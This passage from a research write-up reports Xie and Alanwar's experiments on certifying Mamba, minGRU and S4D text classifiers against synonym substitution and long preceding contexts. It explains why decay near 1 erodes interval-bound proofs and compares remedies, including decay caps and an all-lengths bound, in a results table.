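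The same method can cover every possible text made from a chosen set of words by putting one box around all their embeddings. This worked mainly for a single repeated word, where it succeeded on 53% to 94% of the reviews for S4D models with certified training. However, one of the two highest figures, 93.5%, came from a model that gave the same answer for 80% of the reviews. With the eight most common words of the licence text, no recurrent model in this test exceeded 40%, and with 64 words all the usable ones were at 5% or below. None of these proofs covers an attacker who inserts or deletes words in the passage.

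### Slow channels that training cannot see

Certified training on short texts doesn't necessarily give proofs for long ones. Xie and Alanwar trained models against synonym substitution, in which an attacker may replace any word with one of up to eight similar words. No reviews were certified for models with ordinary training. Models trained with IBP on single reviews had many proofs when each review stood alone, but Mamba and minGRU lost a large share of them when a long context preceded the review.

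This happens because Mamba and minGRU scale each injection by roughly 1 − a, where a is the decay. If each injection can be anything between −(1 − a) and 1 − a, the radius after n tokens is 1 − aⁿ. With a = 0.99999, the radius is only 0.005 after 512 tokens but approaches 1 as the text gets longer. Training on reviews of at most 512 tokens can therefore lower the loss by moving a channel's decay closer to 1, without making the model any more robust over long contexts.

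One remedy is to include the bound for every number of repetitions in the training loss. Another is to cap how long a channel can remember, by multiplying every decay by 1 − 1/512, for example. These are averages over three training runs, with 1,000 test reviews each:

| Model | Training | Clean accuracy | Certified, review alone | Certified, any number of repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| minGRU | IBP | 84.0% | 75.7% | 11.1% |
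| minGRU | IBP with a 128-token cap | 84.5% | 75.4% | 67.3% |
| minGRU | IBP with the all-lengths bound and a 512-token cap | 83.7% | 75.0% | 72.2% |
| Mamba | IBP | 82.1% | 76.1% | 46.1% |
| Mamba | IBP with a 128-token cap | 81.2% | 74.9% | 72.1% |
| Mamba | IBP with the all-lengths bound and a 512-token cap | 72.2% | 65.7% | 65.0% |

For minGRU, the combined remedy kept nearly all the proofs with almost no loss of accuracy. For Mamba, two of the three runs with the combined remedy fell below 78% accuracy, and the short cap alone did better on average. With only three runs per method, the averages for Mamba are very uncertain.

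A capped model gets part of its robustness from forgetting. With a 512-token cap, each channel retains at most 0.03% of its contents after 4,096 tokens. When Xie and Alanwar put the licence text after the review instead of before it, they found no detectable trace of the review after 4,096 tokens in the models with the combined remedy. On a separate memory task, only a 2,048-token cap, twice the span the model had to remember, both preserved the proofs for every number of repetitions and kept memory within five percentage points of plain IBP training.
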